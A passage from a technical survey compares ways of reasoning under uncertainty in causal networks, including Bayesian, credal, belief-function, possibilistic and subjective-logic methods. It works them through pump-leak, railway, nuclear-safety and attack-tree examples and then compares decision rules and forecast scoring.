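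Bjøru and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method finds the corners of the credal set instead. It sets the shares of some types to zero so that the equations have at most one solution, which it keeps if no share is negative. The treatment example has four types and three independent equations, so the method drops one type at a time. Dropping "harmed" gives the corner at 0.139, and dropping "doomed" gives the one at 0.462. Dropping "helped" or "safe" would make another share negative. An ordinary Bayesian calculation at each corner then gives the bounds.

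The method is exact if it tries every choice, but a variable with two yes-or-no causes has 4,368 choices and one with three has about 10¹⁶. The 2025 paper extends the method to one pattern of hidden common cause and to combinations of observational and experimental data. It also tests the effect of ignoring the common cause to reduce computation. The patients' table suggests that this shortcut needs care.

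A newer approach trains a neural network once and reuses it for every problem. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, generate random structural models, sample data from each and train the network to predict the causal quantity from the data. The random models come from a distribution that covers every model with discrete observed variables. In theory, the range of the network's predictions then converges to the true bounds as the amount of data grows.

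In a test on two yes-or-no variables with 100 observations, the network's intervals contained the true bounds in all 100 trials. Their average width was 0.67, compared with 0.71 for an older sampling method, and they took 9 milliseconds to compute instead of more than a second. A simple formula already gives the bounds for two variables, so the method's value depends on larger problems, where its performance is still unknown. Its guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained network.

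### Interventions without probabilities

Cutting arrows is an operation on the graph, so it also works in most of the other approaches. The table compares finding the pump dry with plugging it.

| Approach | Fault beforehand | After finding the pump dry | After plugging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.2 |
| Credal | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.023 to 0.168 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Belief functions, Dempster's rule | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.049 to 0.133 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
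| Possibility of a fault, product-based | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Possibility of a fault, minimum-based | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimum-based network gives the same answer in both cases. A faulty pump that stays dry has possibility min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3, so the operator learns nothing from the observation. The network still distinguishes seeing from doing in principle, but its coarse scale can hide the difference.

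Benferhat and Tabia (2010), in *Min-based causal possibilistic networks*, show that cutting arrows in such a network is equivalent to applying a possibilistic version of Jeffrey's rule. This rule revises beliefs when evidence changes the degrees of some events without making them certain, and it must leave every degree conditional on those events unchanged. With minimum-based degrees, that can be impossible. In their dental example, a patient with a cavity has an infection to degree 0.8 and none to degree 0.6. If a survey lowers the possibility of a cavity to 0.2, both degrees fall to 0.2, so infection no longer ranks above no infection. For interventions, however, they prove that the rule always has exactly one solution. Their method also accounts for the order of observation and action, which matters in any approach. An operator who sees a leak and then plugs it should still assign probability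 0.636 to a fault, while one who plugs the pump first learns nothing about a fault from the pump being dry.

Belief networks handle an intervention that is known to have happened in the same way, by cutting arrows or, equivalently, by adding a node for the action as a new cause. *Causal Belief Networks* (Boukhris, Benferhat and Elouedi, 2013) uses the extra node for actions that may not have happened. In its example, a friend adds white powder to your coffee, and the powder is sugar with probability 0.245, salt with 0.745 and flour with 0.01. The calculation discounts "sugar makes the coffee sweet" to a mass of 0.245 and combines it, by Dempster's rule, with what the original preparation implies about sweetness. For coffee made with sugar, the belief that it is sweet rises from 0.8 to 0.845.

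The method does less well for coffee made without sugar. The belief in "sweet" rises only from 0.1 to 0.18, although there is a 0.245 chance that the friend added sugar, which by assumption makes any coffee sweet. Dempster's rule treats the original preparation and the friend's action as contradictory evidence and discards part of the conflict, but an action that overrides a cause doesn't contradict it. Averaging the results with and without the action would be better, and gives 0.245 + 0.745 × 0.1 = 0.32.

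Conditional embedding also makes a hidden counterfactual assumption. With exact leak rates of 0.7 with the fault and 0.1 without it, Dempster's rule puts a mass of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on "leaks if and only if it has the fault", but the data are consistent with any value from 0.6 to 0.7. The rule gives a single figure because it assumes that whether a pump would leak with the fault is independent of whether it would leak without it, which no rig run can test.

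Jiroušek and Shenoy give a treatment that covers several approaches at once, within Shenoy's valuation networks. It applies to probability, product-based possibility, belief functions and Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, which grades disbelief in whole numbers. They build a network by composing its tables one after another, where each new table adds only what the earlier ones leave open. The placing of brackets then separates seeing from doing:

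1. To condition on a dry pump, compose the fault and leak tables first and then put "dry" in front of the result. The combined table still has something to say about faults in dry pumps, and the probability of a fault becomes 0.077.
2. To plug the pump, start with "dry", then add the fault table, then the leak table. By that point nothing is open for the leak table to settle, and the probability of a fault stays at 0.2.

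They also repeat the hidden-variable example using possibilities. Observing X = 0 gives Z = 0 a possibility of 0.5, while setting X to 0 gives both values of Z a possibility of 1, which provides no information about Z. They prove the general result for belief functions but give no numerical example, because even three yes-or-no variables can involve up to 255 sets.

Fuzzy cognitive maps have a close counterpart to the do-operator. Holding a concept at a fixed level, as in the earlier run with repairs held at zero, makes the map ignore every arrow into that concept. But a map can't condition on an observation, so it can't contrast observing a value with setting it. The question of identifiability doesn't arise either, because the analyst assumes the effects by choosing the weights from judgement, rather than estimating them from data that a hidden cause could distort.

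Subjective networks do not seem to have a standard do-operator, although an analyst can delete the arrows by hand and enter a fully certain opinion. The predicted probability depends on the choice of base rate. After a repair, the leak opinion is the one for sound pumps, (0.05, 0.85, 0.1), and with a base rate of 0.5 its projected probability is 0.1. If the analyst derived the leak's base rate from the fault's and keeps the old value of 0.38, the probability is 0.088. If the analyst recalculates it for a pump that cannot have the fault, both the base rate and the probability fall to 0.056. The analyst can avoid this choice by dropping the base rates and using the belief-function version, which gives 0.05 to 0.15.

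## The approaches run on the same networks

We have now used each approach to estimate how probable a pump leak is, and how probable a fault is once a leak has appeared.

| Approach | Leak | Fault given a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, raw proportions | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.22 (standard deviation 0.095) | 0.636 (about 0.24) |
| Credal | 0.105 to 0.345 | 0.308 to 0.873 |
| Belief functions, Dempster's rule | 0.101 to 0.351 | 0.615 to 0.684 |
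| Belief functions, Fagin and Halpern's formula | 0.101 to 0.351 | 0.308 to 0.873 |
| Fuzzy probabilities | 0.105 to 0.345, peak 0.22 | 0.308 to 0.873, peak 0.636 |
| Possibilistic, product-based | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Possibilistic, minimum-based | 0 to 0.3 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Subjective logic, fault base rate 0.2 for diagnosis | 0.22 (uncertainty 0.23) | 0.636 (uncertainty 0.215) |

The possibilistic figures run from necessity to possibility and are not bounds on a probability. The table leaves out fuzzy cognitive maps, which give no probabilities.

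Apart from the possibilistic networks, the approaches give nearly the same results for the leak. Their results for the fault differ much more, with ranges from 0.07 to 0.57 wide. Two variables are too few to tell whether this pattern is general, but several researchers have compared competing approaches on larger problems.

### Evidential and credal networks with logic gates

The evidential and credal networks that Misuri and colleagues compared both describe attacks on a chemical storage site. The model has eight basic events, each with a mass of 0.1 on "either", so an event with a mass of 0.2 on "yes" has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. AND and OR gates connect these events to the outcome. An attack succeeds if five of the events all occur and at least one of the other three also occurs.

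The evidential network gave success a belief of 0.00167 and a plausibility of 0.00956, and the credal network gave the same two figures as its bounds. Both can be checked by hand:

lower: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.00167

upper: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.00956

The two networks had to agree here. The pump's leak figures differed slightly because one calculation multiplies two leak rates where the credal calculation takes the smaller one. A logic gate's table contains only zeros and ones, and the product of two such numbers is always the smaller of them. With AND and OR gates, making a basic event more probable also never makes success less probable. Both networks therefore get their lower figure by counting every undecided mass as "no" and their upper figure by counting it as "yes".

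Misuri and colleagues conclude that the two methods are substantially equivalent for forward reasoning, but this does not hold for every gate. For some situations they suggest another gate that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. If the inputs are independent and each has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, the credal network gives this gate a probability between 0.42 and 0.50, while the evidential network gives 0.30 to 0.66. The evidential interval is wider because the undecided part of one input can depend on the other input, whereas the credal network's strong extension keeps the two independent.

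### Updating an evidential network

Misuri and colleagues claim that evidential networks cannot be updated because commercial Bayesian software has no rules for updating masses and the rules in the literature are controversial. Both points are true, but Dempster's rule and the generalised Bayesian theorem can still update these networks.

Suppose an attack has succeeded. Under either method the five necessary events must have occurred. Of the other three, take the least probable, which had a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 beforehand. The plausibility that at least one of the three occurred is 0.664, and Dempster's rule gives

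belief: (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.664 = 0.214

plausibility: 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.664 = 0.301

The credal network gave an interval of 0.161 to 0.362, more than twice as wide as the evidential network's. So the evidential network can be updated, but it doesn't give the same interval as the credal network.

Of the credal programs, JavaBayes correctly gave the five necessary events a probability of 1 after a successful attack, but GL2U gave one of them 0.12 to 0.24. Misuri and colleagues trace the error to GL2U's algorithm, which cannot update a network whose tables contain only zeros and ones.

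### Doubt about the gates

To get round this problem, they softened the gates, replacing every 0 in the tables with 0.01 and every 1 with 0.99. The two programs then roughly agreed on the probability of a successful attack, but softening the gates had raised that probability. JavaBayes now gave 0.0367 to 0.0467, where the exact gates had given 0.00167 to 0.00956, so the new lower bound was nearly four times the old upper bound.

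Most of the increase comes from the three gates nearest the outcome. Each now comes out true by mistake 1 per cent of the time, so an attack would succeed with a probability of about 0.03 even if none of their input events occurred. With an error rate of 0.001, the network gives about 0.005 to 0.013, which overlaps the original interval.

The first interval used ranges for all eight basic events but treated the gates as exact, so it did not account for the possibility that the analyst had missed a way an attack could succeed or be stopped. Masses and credal sets gave the same result, but a small change to the gates moved that result outside the first interval.

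Misuri and colleagues suggest that softer gates may be better where there is so much uncertainty, but the figure of 0.01 has no evidence behind it either. If each gate's error rate could be anything from 0 to 0.01, the probability of success would be roughly 0.002 to 0.05, which is the fairer answer for someone who doubts the gates.

### Variables with more states

Belief functions also lose precision when variables have more than two states. Sangalli and colleagues measured the loss on chains of variables with randomly chosen intervals. After one step, the belief intervals were wider than the credal ones by the following amounts.

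| States per variable | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard masses | 19% | 26% | 39% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Tailored masses | 19% | 26% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 32% |

The standard masses put weight on single states, on every set that leaves out one state, and on the full set. Some intervals don't fit this pattern, and the program must widen them before continuing. A linear programme chooses the tailored masses to give the narrowest answer to the question at hand, under a restriction that keeps the answer from excluding possible networks.

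One example has an urn with 100 balls and four biased coins. Somebody draws a ball and tosses the coin that matches its colour.

| Colour | Probability of drawing it | Lowest probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.06 to 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0.10 to 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Blue | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Yellow | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.2 |

The probability of heads is lowest when yellow is as common as possible and blue takes as much of the rest as it can, which gives an exact lower bound of 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.328. The standard masses give 0.253 and the tailored masses 0.286. Both are safe but too low, for the same reason as in the pump network. Mass that is undecided between all four colours is multiplied by only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04, although every coin lands heads with a probability of at least 0.2.

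For the pump, the belief interval for a leak is only 4 per cent wider than the credal one, because the pump's inputs are narrower than the random intervals in the experiment. The loss of precision grew with chain length but levelled off at about 40 per cent for two-state variables. With five states, the belief intervals became about twice as wide as the credal ones. When Sangalli and colleagues limited the width of the input intervals, the tailored masses gave answers that were almost never more than three times as wide as the widest input, even on chains of 20 five-state variables. The standard masses did much worse because the program had to keep widening the intervals.

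They also tried carrying the full mass function along the chain instead of reducing it to intervals after each step. The results were worse on average than with the tailored masses and were not guaranteed to contain the credal bounds.

### Five measures on one graph

In the Calgary doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Models in the Context of Biometric Authentication Systems*, Eastwood (2019) keeps one causal graph of how travellers' identity documents are checked and changes only its tables. The five versions use probabilities, fuzzy probabilities, probability intervals, Dempster-Shafer masses and the masses of Dezert and Smarandache's rival theory.

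For intervals, Eastwood's procedure multiplies the table entries to get an interval for every complete state, sums over the variables of no interest, and then conditions on the observations. For the pump, this gives 0.095 to 0.375 for a leak, the same overly wide interval as the careless calculation in the credal approach. It gives 0.308 to 0.873 for a fault given a leak, which is exact because the conditioning formula sets the chance of "fault and leak" to one end of its interval and "no fault and leak" to the opposite end, and here a single fault rate produces both extremes. Eastwood also warns that an interval distribution over several variables no longer records which of them are independent.

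The Dempster-Shafer version uses conditional embedding. Eastwood proves that the tables never conflict before observations arrive, and that a program can enter the observations into each table separately, which is another way to update an evidential network.

Dezert and Smarandache allow mass on combinations like "fault and no fault", which represent contradictory evidence. Eastwood converts these to ordinary masses by adding the whole amount to each side and rescaling later. If the pump's 0.2 were on "fault and no fault" instead of "either", the masses would become 0.3 for a fault and 0.9 for no fault, then 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling. This would remove all the uncertainty, so the conversion seems a poor way to handle contradictory reports.

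### A railway fault with conflicting symptoms

Railways detect trains by passing a current through the rails. Poor conduction makes an empty section appear occupied, and Verbert and colleagues compared Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for diagnosing whether the cause is a rail defect or an electrical disturbance. A rail defect develops exponentially with probability 0.85 and affects only one section. An electrical disturbance appears abruptly or intermittently, and with probability 0.7 it affects other sections of the same track.

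The observations are uncertain too. One source gives a probability of 0.3 that the behaviour is intermittent, another excludes gradual change, and a third gives a probability of 0.8 that other sections of the same track are affected. Where the rules or reports don't distinguish between possibilities, the Bayesian version divides the probability evenly among them, and it starts each fault at a probability of 1/2. The Dempster-Shafer version leaves the mass on the set of those possibilities and starts from a vacuous mass function.

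| | Bayesian: electrical | Masses: electrical | Masses: rail defect | Masses: either | Masses: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.983 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Electrical faults always intermittent | 0.985 | 0.718 | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.207 |

The second row changes one rule, so that an electrical disturbance is always intermittent. The most plausible behaviour under the Dempster-Shafer reading is abrupt, with a mass of 0.7, but that no longer fits an electrical disturbance and rarely fits a rail defect. The Bayesian answer hardly changes. Verbert and colleagues suggest that the conflict may point to an unreliable report or to a fault that is not on the list.

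The actual conflict is larger than the table suggests, because the 0.207 covers only the last step of their calculation. An earlier step, which combines the reports about timing with the rules, had already discarded a conflict of 0.595 and rescaled the rest. Keeping the conflict at every step puts 0.679 on the empty set and only 0.291 on an electrical disturbance.

The comparison also mixes differences in calculus with differences in how the reports were interpreted. The Bayesian version spreads the 0.7 for "not intermittent" over three kinds of behaviour. After gradual change is excluded, it favours intermittent over abrupt by 9 to 7, while the Dempster-Shafer version favours abrupt by 7 to 3. If the Bayesian version also used 7 to 3, its answer would still be 0.973. The remaining gap comes from the calculus, because Bayes' theorem compares the two faults only with each other, so a poor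 fit to both cancels out.

### When the inputs are ranges

In *Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems*, Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues studied a nuclear safety problem in which operators who have failed at one task may be more likely to fail at the next. Analysts grade this dependence as zero, low, medium, high or complete, based on how close in time the tasks are and how similar their cues, goals and performers are. A fuzzy expert system applies if-then rules to these inputs, each to the degree that the inputs match its conditions.

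The Bayesian network and the fuzzy system started from the same 24 expert rules. The standard methods for filling in the remaining rules and probabilities differ between the two, so the Bayesian network gave a dependence level about one grade higher. To compare only how the systems treat uncertainty, Baraldi and colleagues then copied the fuzzy rules into the Bayesian tables as zeros and ones.

The two systems gave similar results with exact inputs. For two actions about 15 minutes apart in a reactor emergency, the fuzzy system gave "low" a degree of 0.8, "medium" 0.2 and "zero" 0.15, and the Bayesian network also gave "low" the highest probability. Replacing the 15 minutes with a range of 5 to 20 minutes changed the results little. In a third case, the similarity of cues, goals and performers was known only to lie between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fuzzy system gave "low", "medium"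 and "high" a degree of 1 each, while the Bayesian network put most of the probability on "low" and "medium".

A fuzzy rule takes full effect if any value in the range fits its conditions perfectly. The Bayesian network assumes that all values in the range are equally probable, which gives "high" similarity of cues a probability of 0.734 and "complete" similarity 0.253. "High" dependence requires complete similarity of both cues and performers, so its probability is about 0.253 × 0.253 = 0.06. That figure assumes that the values are equally probable and that the two inputs are independent, and the analyst has no evidence for either assumption. A cautious analyst would therefore report high dependence with the fuzzy system and medium with the Bayesian network. Baraldi and colleagues point out that sets of probabilities could represent such a range without assuming that its values are equally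 probable.

The Bayesian output is easier to use, because safety analyses of nuclear plants need probabilities. In another example, operators would fail at the second of two tasks with a probability of 0.001 if the tasks were independent. For operators who had failed at the first task, the Bayesian network gave a median probability of 0.04, with a 90 per cent range from 0.0006 to 0.2. The fuzzy system gave 0.05, and its cut at height 0.1 ran from 0.0004 to 0.93, with no stated chance of containing the true value. Baraldi and colleagues prefer the Bayesian network where analysts can assign probabilities to the inputs, and the fuzzy system where they know very little. They say they have no data to show which system is more accurate.

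### Checking the stated uncertainty

In *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) could measure accuracy because they generated the true table entries themselves, at random. They gave each method 10, 50 or 100 simulated observations per entry and had it estimate the probabilities of some variables after observing others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each network and sample size, and compared each method's actual error with the error its stated uncertainty implied. The errors are root mean squares, which measure the typical distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

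The table shows the results for a network of nine yes-or-no variables.

| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Stated error | Actual error, 100 observations | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order, tracking dependence | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Second-order, assuming independence | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Subjective Bayesian network | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
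| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Subjective-logic operators | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Belief functions | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Credal network | 0.163 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

Their own method, in the first row, turns the network into a probabilistic circuit, a diagram of the sums and products needed to compute the answer. Each entry in the network's probability tables has a Beta distribution, and the program records how the intermediate results depend on one another. This matters when reasoning backward, because the same entries appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem. Ignoring the dependence leaves the estimates unchanged but overstates their error, by almost 80 per cent with 100 observations. The subjective Bayesian network, which passes messages between nodes and approximates them by Beta distributions, does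 equally well but only works on graphs without loops.

The belief functions use the generalised Bayesian theorem and give estimates almost as accurate as those of the best methods, but with 100 observations their stated error is less than half the actual error. The interval was also too narrow for the pump, where Dempster's rule gave 0.615 to 0.684 for a fault from only a few dozen observations. The credal networks overstate the error by 23 per cent with 10 observations and 38 per cent with 100. This is less serious because a credal interval is meant to contain the worst case, and the test treats it as if it described a typical error.

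The subjective-logic operators were the least accurate, and they also understated their errors. This test is harder on them than the pump example because a circuit applies an operator at every sum, product and division, and each approximation feeds into the next. On a different problem, inferring who smokes in a group of friends who influence one another, the operators' error with 100 observations was 0.052, compared with 0.035 for Cerutti and colleagues' method.

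The simulation suits Bayesian methods in one respect, because Cerutti and colleagues drew the true probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, as a uniform prior assumes. When most of the true probabilities are close to zero, as with serious accidents, a uniform prior would make the estimates too high, and a second-order network that used it would probably understate its errors.

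## Choosing an approach for a risk assessment

Suppose shutting the pump down costs 30 and prevents a leak that would cost 100. The expected loss from keeping the pump running is 100 times the probability of a leak, so a shutdown is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.3. The Bayesian estimate of 0.22 gives an expected loss of 22, so the operator keeps the pump running. The credal interval of 0.105 to 0.345 gives an expected loss between 10.5 and 34.5, which could be above or below 30. The operator therefore needs a rule for choosing between options when expected losses are intervals.

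### Decision rules for intervals

| Rule | How it works | Running on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Take the lowest expected loss under one distribution | 22 | Run |
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | Take the lowest upper limit | 34.5 | Shut down |
| Best case | Take the lowest lower limit | 10.5 | Run |
| Hurwicz | Give the upper limit weight α and the lower limit 1 − α | 10.5 + 24α | Shut down if α is above 0.81 |
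| Minimax regret | Take the smallest possible excess over the better option | 4.5, against 19.5 for a shutdown | Run |
| Interval dominance | Reject an option if its best case is worse than another's worst case | 10.5 to 34.5 | Both remain |
| Maximality | Reject an option if some other option is better under every distribution | 19.5 better to 4.5 worse than a shutdown | Both remain |
| E-admissibility | Keep every option that is best under at least one distribution | Best if the leak probability is below 0.3 | Both remain |

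The choice of calculus has little effect on the decision here. Belief functions give a loss of 10.1 to 35.1, and fuzzy probabilities have the credal interval as their base, so the same decision rules give the same decisions. Changing the input intervals can change the decision. With s = 1 in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the upper limit of the loss drops to 25.5, and the operator keeps running under every rule.

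The choice of calculus can matter more when diagnosing a fault. Suppose that opening a leaking pump costs 50 and leaving a faulty one in service costs 100. Dempster's rule gives an expected loss of 61.5 to 68.4 for leaving the pump in service, so the mechanic opens it under every decision rule in the table. The credal approach gives a loss of 30.8 to 87.3, a range that includes 50, so the last three decision rules don't exclude either option.

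With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, but interval dominance can keep an option that both reject. With more options, all three rules can differ. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares them using the example of a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7.

| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
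|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | The same three, and best case |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality, worst case |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

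Option 6 survives interval dominance because its interval overlaps the others, although option 1 has a higher expected gain at every allowed probability of heads. Option 5 is the worst-case choice and survives maximality, but no single probability makes it best. Choosing option 2 with a probability of 20 per cent and option 3 otherwise gives an expected gain of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which rejects option 5. A practical drawback of the worst-case rule is that it usually selects a single option even when the analyst knows nothing. Under the other three rules, the list of surviving options shrinks as the evidence improves.

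Antonucci's network for no-fly areas uses interval dominance. In a simulated intrusion by a low-flying helicopter, the network ruled out a terrorist and a pilot who had strayed by mistake, but it could not distinguish a deliberate provocateur from a damaged aircraft. When the simulation included better height sensors, the network correctly identified the provocateur.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews the decision rules for masses. Smets's pignistic rule splits each mass evenly among the states in its set and then maximises expected utility. For the pump, the leak gets its belief of 0.101 plus half of the undecided mass of 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.226. The expected loss from running on is then 22.6, so the operator keeps the pump running. Smets argued that anyone who bets needs probabilities to avoid a sure loss, and that only this conversion fits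 expected utility. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the analyst lists four kinds of leak instead of one, the leak gets four fifths of the undecided mass, the expected loss rises to 30.1 and the operator shuts the pump down. Smets's answer was to fix the list of states before the bet, but Denœux notes that there may be no clear basis for choosing it.

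Minimax regret has a similar fault, since adding an option can change which of the original options it selects. In Denœux's investment example, stock 2 has the smallest maximum regret of four stocks, but when a fifth stock is added, stock 4 does.

The second-order Bayesian network leads to the same decision as the ordinary one, but it can also be used to estimate the value of more evidence. If the leak rate has a Beta distribution with mean 0.22 and standard deviation 0.095, it has a probability of about 0.2 of exceeding 0.3, in which case learning the exact rate would change the decision. Averaged over all possible rates, learning the exact rate would save about 1.3 per pump, so an inspection programme that costs more than this per pump is not worth buying for this decision alone.

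### What each approach asks of experts

The table gives the number of free parameters for a five-state variable when it has no causes and when it has two three-state causes, so that its conditional table has nine rows.

| Approach | One row | Nine rows |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4 probabilities | 36 |
| Second-order Bayesian (Dirichlet) | 5 counts | 45 |
| Credal, with intervals | 10 bounds | 90 |
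| Possibilistic | 4 degrees | 36 |
| Fuzzy, with triangles | 15 values | 135 |
| Belief functions | 30 masses | 270 |
| Subjective logic | 5 opinion components and 4 base rates | 49, if the rows share base rates |

Belief functions need the most numbers, because a variable with five states has 31 non-empty sets of states, whose masses must sum to 1. These counts overestimate the work, though, because an expert can leave most masses at zero and can skip a probability bound by leaving it at 0 or 1. A Bayesian expert must supply four probabilities (the fifth follows from them), including any with no evidence behind them. Rohmer adds that experts may be more comfortable with orderings ("a drip is more likely than a gush") than with exact values. An ordering defines a credal set directly, while a Bayesian has to convert it into a prior or a constraint on the estimates.

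Bayesian networks have the best software. Misuri and colleagues drew theirs in GeNIe, a general-purpose program, but they name only two available tools for credal networks, JavaBayes and GL2U. Credal networks often take less computing time than the worst-case theory suggests. Antonucci's intruder network took a few seconds on a Pentium 4 with an approximate method. The debris-flow network was equivalent to about 500 Bayesian networks, so Antonucci ran them all to compute exact bounds.

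### Scoring the forecasts

An organisation that makes many forecasts can use the Brier score to assess those that are single probabilities. The score is a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the forecast. An analyst who believes that the leak probability is 0.22 expects a penalty of 0.172 for reporting 0.22 and 0.178 for reporting 0.3. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the honest report always has a better expected score than any other.

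Interval forecasts are harder to score than single probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, try a Brier score that uses the upper limit if the event happens and the lower limit if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says "0 to 1" is then never penalized. They prove that no strictly proper score for interval forecasts can be a single real number. They propose a lexicographic score instead, which is a list of numbers compared in order, so that later numbers only break ties. It works if the forecaster follows the worst-case rule, or uses that rule to choose among the E-admissible reports.

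A forecaster with a set of probabilities also has a set of expected scores for each possible report, and so may be unable to rank the reports. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes that the decision-maker give the forecaster a probability distribution over the rules they might use to combine the set, such as averaging or taking the worst case. The decision-maker does not reveal the exact rule, because the forecaster could exploit it. A score randomised over that distribution is strictly proper.

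An ordinary strictly proper score can also reveal a set, if one knows how the forecaster makes decisions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which forecasts remain acceptable under three rules:

1. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set.
2. Under maximality, they also include everything between the set's smallest and largest values.
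3. Under the worst-case rule, there is only one acceptable forecast. With the Brier score it is 0.5, or the nearest value to 0.5 that the set's range allows.

A worst-case forecaster with the pump's credal interval would therefore report a probability of 0.345 for a leak and 0.5 for a fault given a leak. Under another strictly proper score, a forecaster with the same beliefs would report 0.577 for a fault given a leak.

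Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* uses a version of the impossibility theorem to argue against Joyce, who holds both that beliefs should be judged by their accuracy and that they can be sets of probabilities. A risk analyst has a smaller problem. An operator can check whether the leak frequency of a large fleet falls inside the stated interval, but wide intervals pass this test more easily, so someone must also decide how wide an interval is acceptable.

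### Matching the approach to the problem

When data are plentiful, a Bayesian network is the natural choice. Rohmer mentions a fire-safety network whose builders had more than a million simulation results. With that much data, intervals based on counts are too narrow to affect most decisions, and errors they don't cover matter more. One source of such error is dividing continuous quantities into classes, which a discrete network requires. In one comparison on a small lake-chlorophyll network, no method of dividing them was best on every measure. Another source is filling gaps in the records, because common methods assume that values are missing at random.

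The analyst's assumptions matter much more when events are rare. If a valve has worked 1,000 times without failing, a uniform prior puts its failure probability at about 0.001, while the imprecise Dirichlet model gives 0 to 0.002 with s = 2 and 0 to 0.01 with s = 10. If an accident would be very damaging, the decision can depend on this choice, and a credal network at least makes that visible. Records from similar valves are a better remedy, and a Bayesian prior is a convenient way to include them.

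Walley proposed a scale that turns vague verbal judgements into probability bounds. Misuri and colleagues give two entries from it: "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 0.25, and "quite probable" means at least 0.6. Suppose a fitter says that a fault is very unlikely, that a faulty pump quite probably leaks, and that a sound pump is very unlikely to leak. The leak probability is then between 0 and 0.44, and the probability of a fault given a leak is between 0 and 1. This result is disappointing but accurate, since the fitter's judgements aren't enough to decide whether to shut down. Fuzzy probabilities would produce a more informative shape, but the extra information would come from the curves the analyst attached to the words.

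When sources deserve unequal trust and there is some record of their past accuracy, the best choice is a Bayesian network with a reliability variable for each source. It lowers the reliability of sources that contradict each other, and it can represent a shared cause of error. Subjective logic is a quicker way to track who reported what to whom, provided the analyst avoids counting a witness twice. Credal networks are useful for sensors whose error rates are known only as ranges. In Antonucci's example, two identical sensors each report whether a condition holds, and the condition has a prior probability of 0.5. If the error rates are between 0 and 0.1 and both sensors report that the condition holds, its probability rises to at least 0.988. If they disagree, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because either sensor might be perfect. A minimum error rate of 0.01 narrows that range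 to between 0.08 and 0.92.

Diagnosis depends on the base rate, so the analyst should work on estimating it first. A mechanic who starts from a vacuous mass and uses Dempster's rule would open every leaking pump, even in a fleet where the fault is rare. A Bayesian network with a defensible fault rate avoids this, and so does a credal network with a range of fault rates.

A risk assessment with hidden common causes needs a structural causal model. If the model's bounds are too wide to settle the decision, as they were for the 700 patients, running an experiment or measuring the suspected common cause would be more useful than collecting more data of the same kind.

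### Decisions that a regulator will review

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, has unusually detailed guidance on uncertainty. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), its Scientific Committee prefers probability as the measure of uncertainty because decision-makers need to know how likely the alternatives are. The committee holds that subjective probability can quantify uncertainty about any well-defined question, and it mentions possibility theory and imprecise probabilities only briefly, among other methods.

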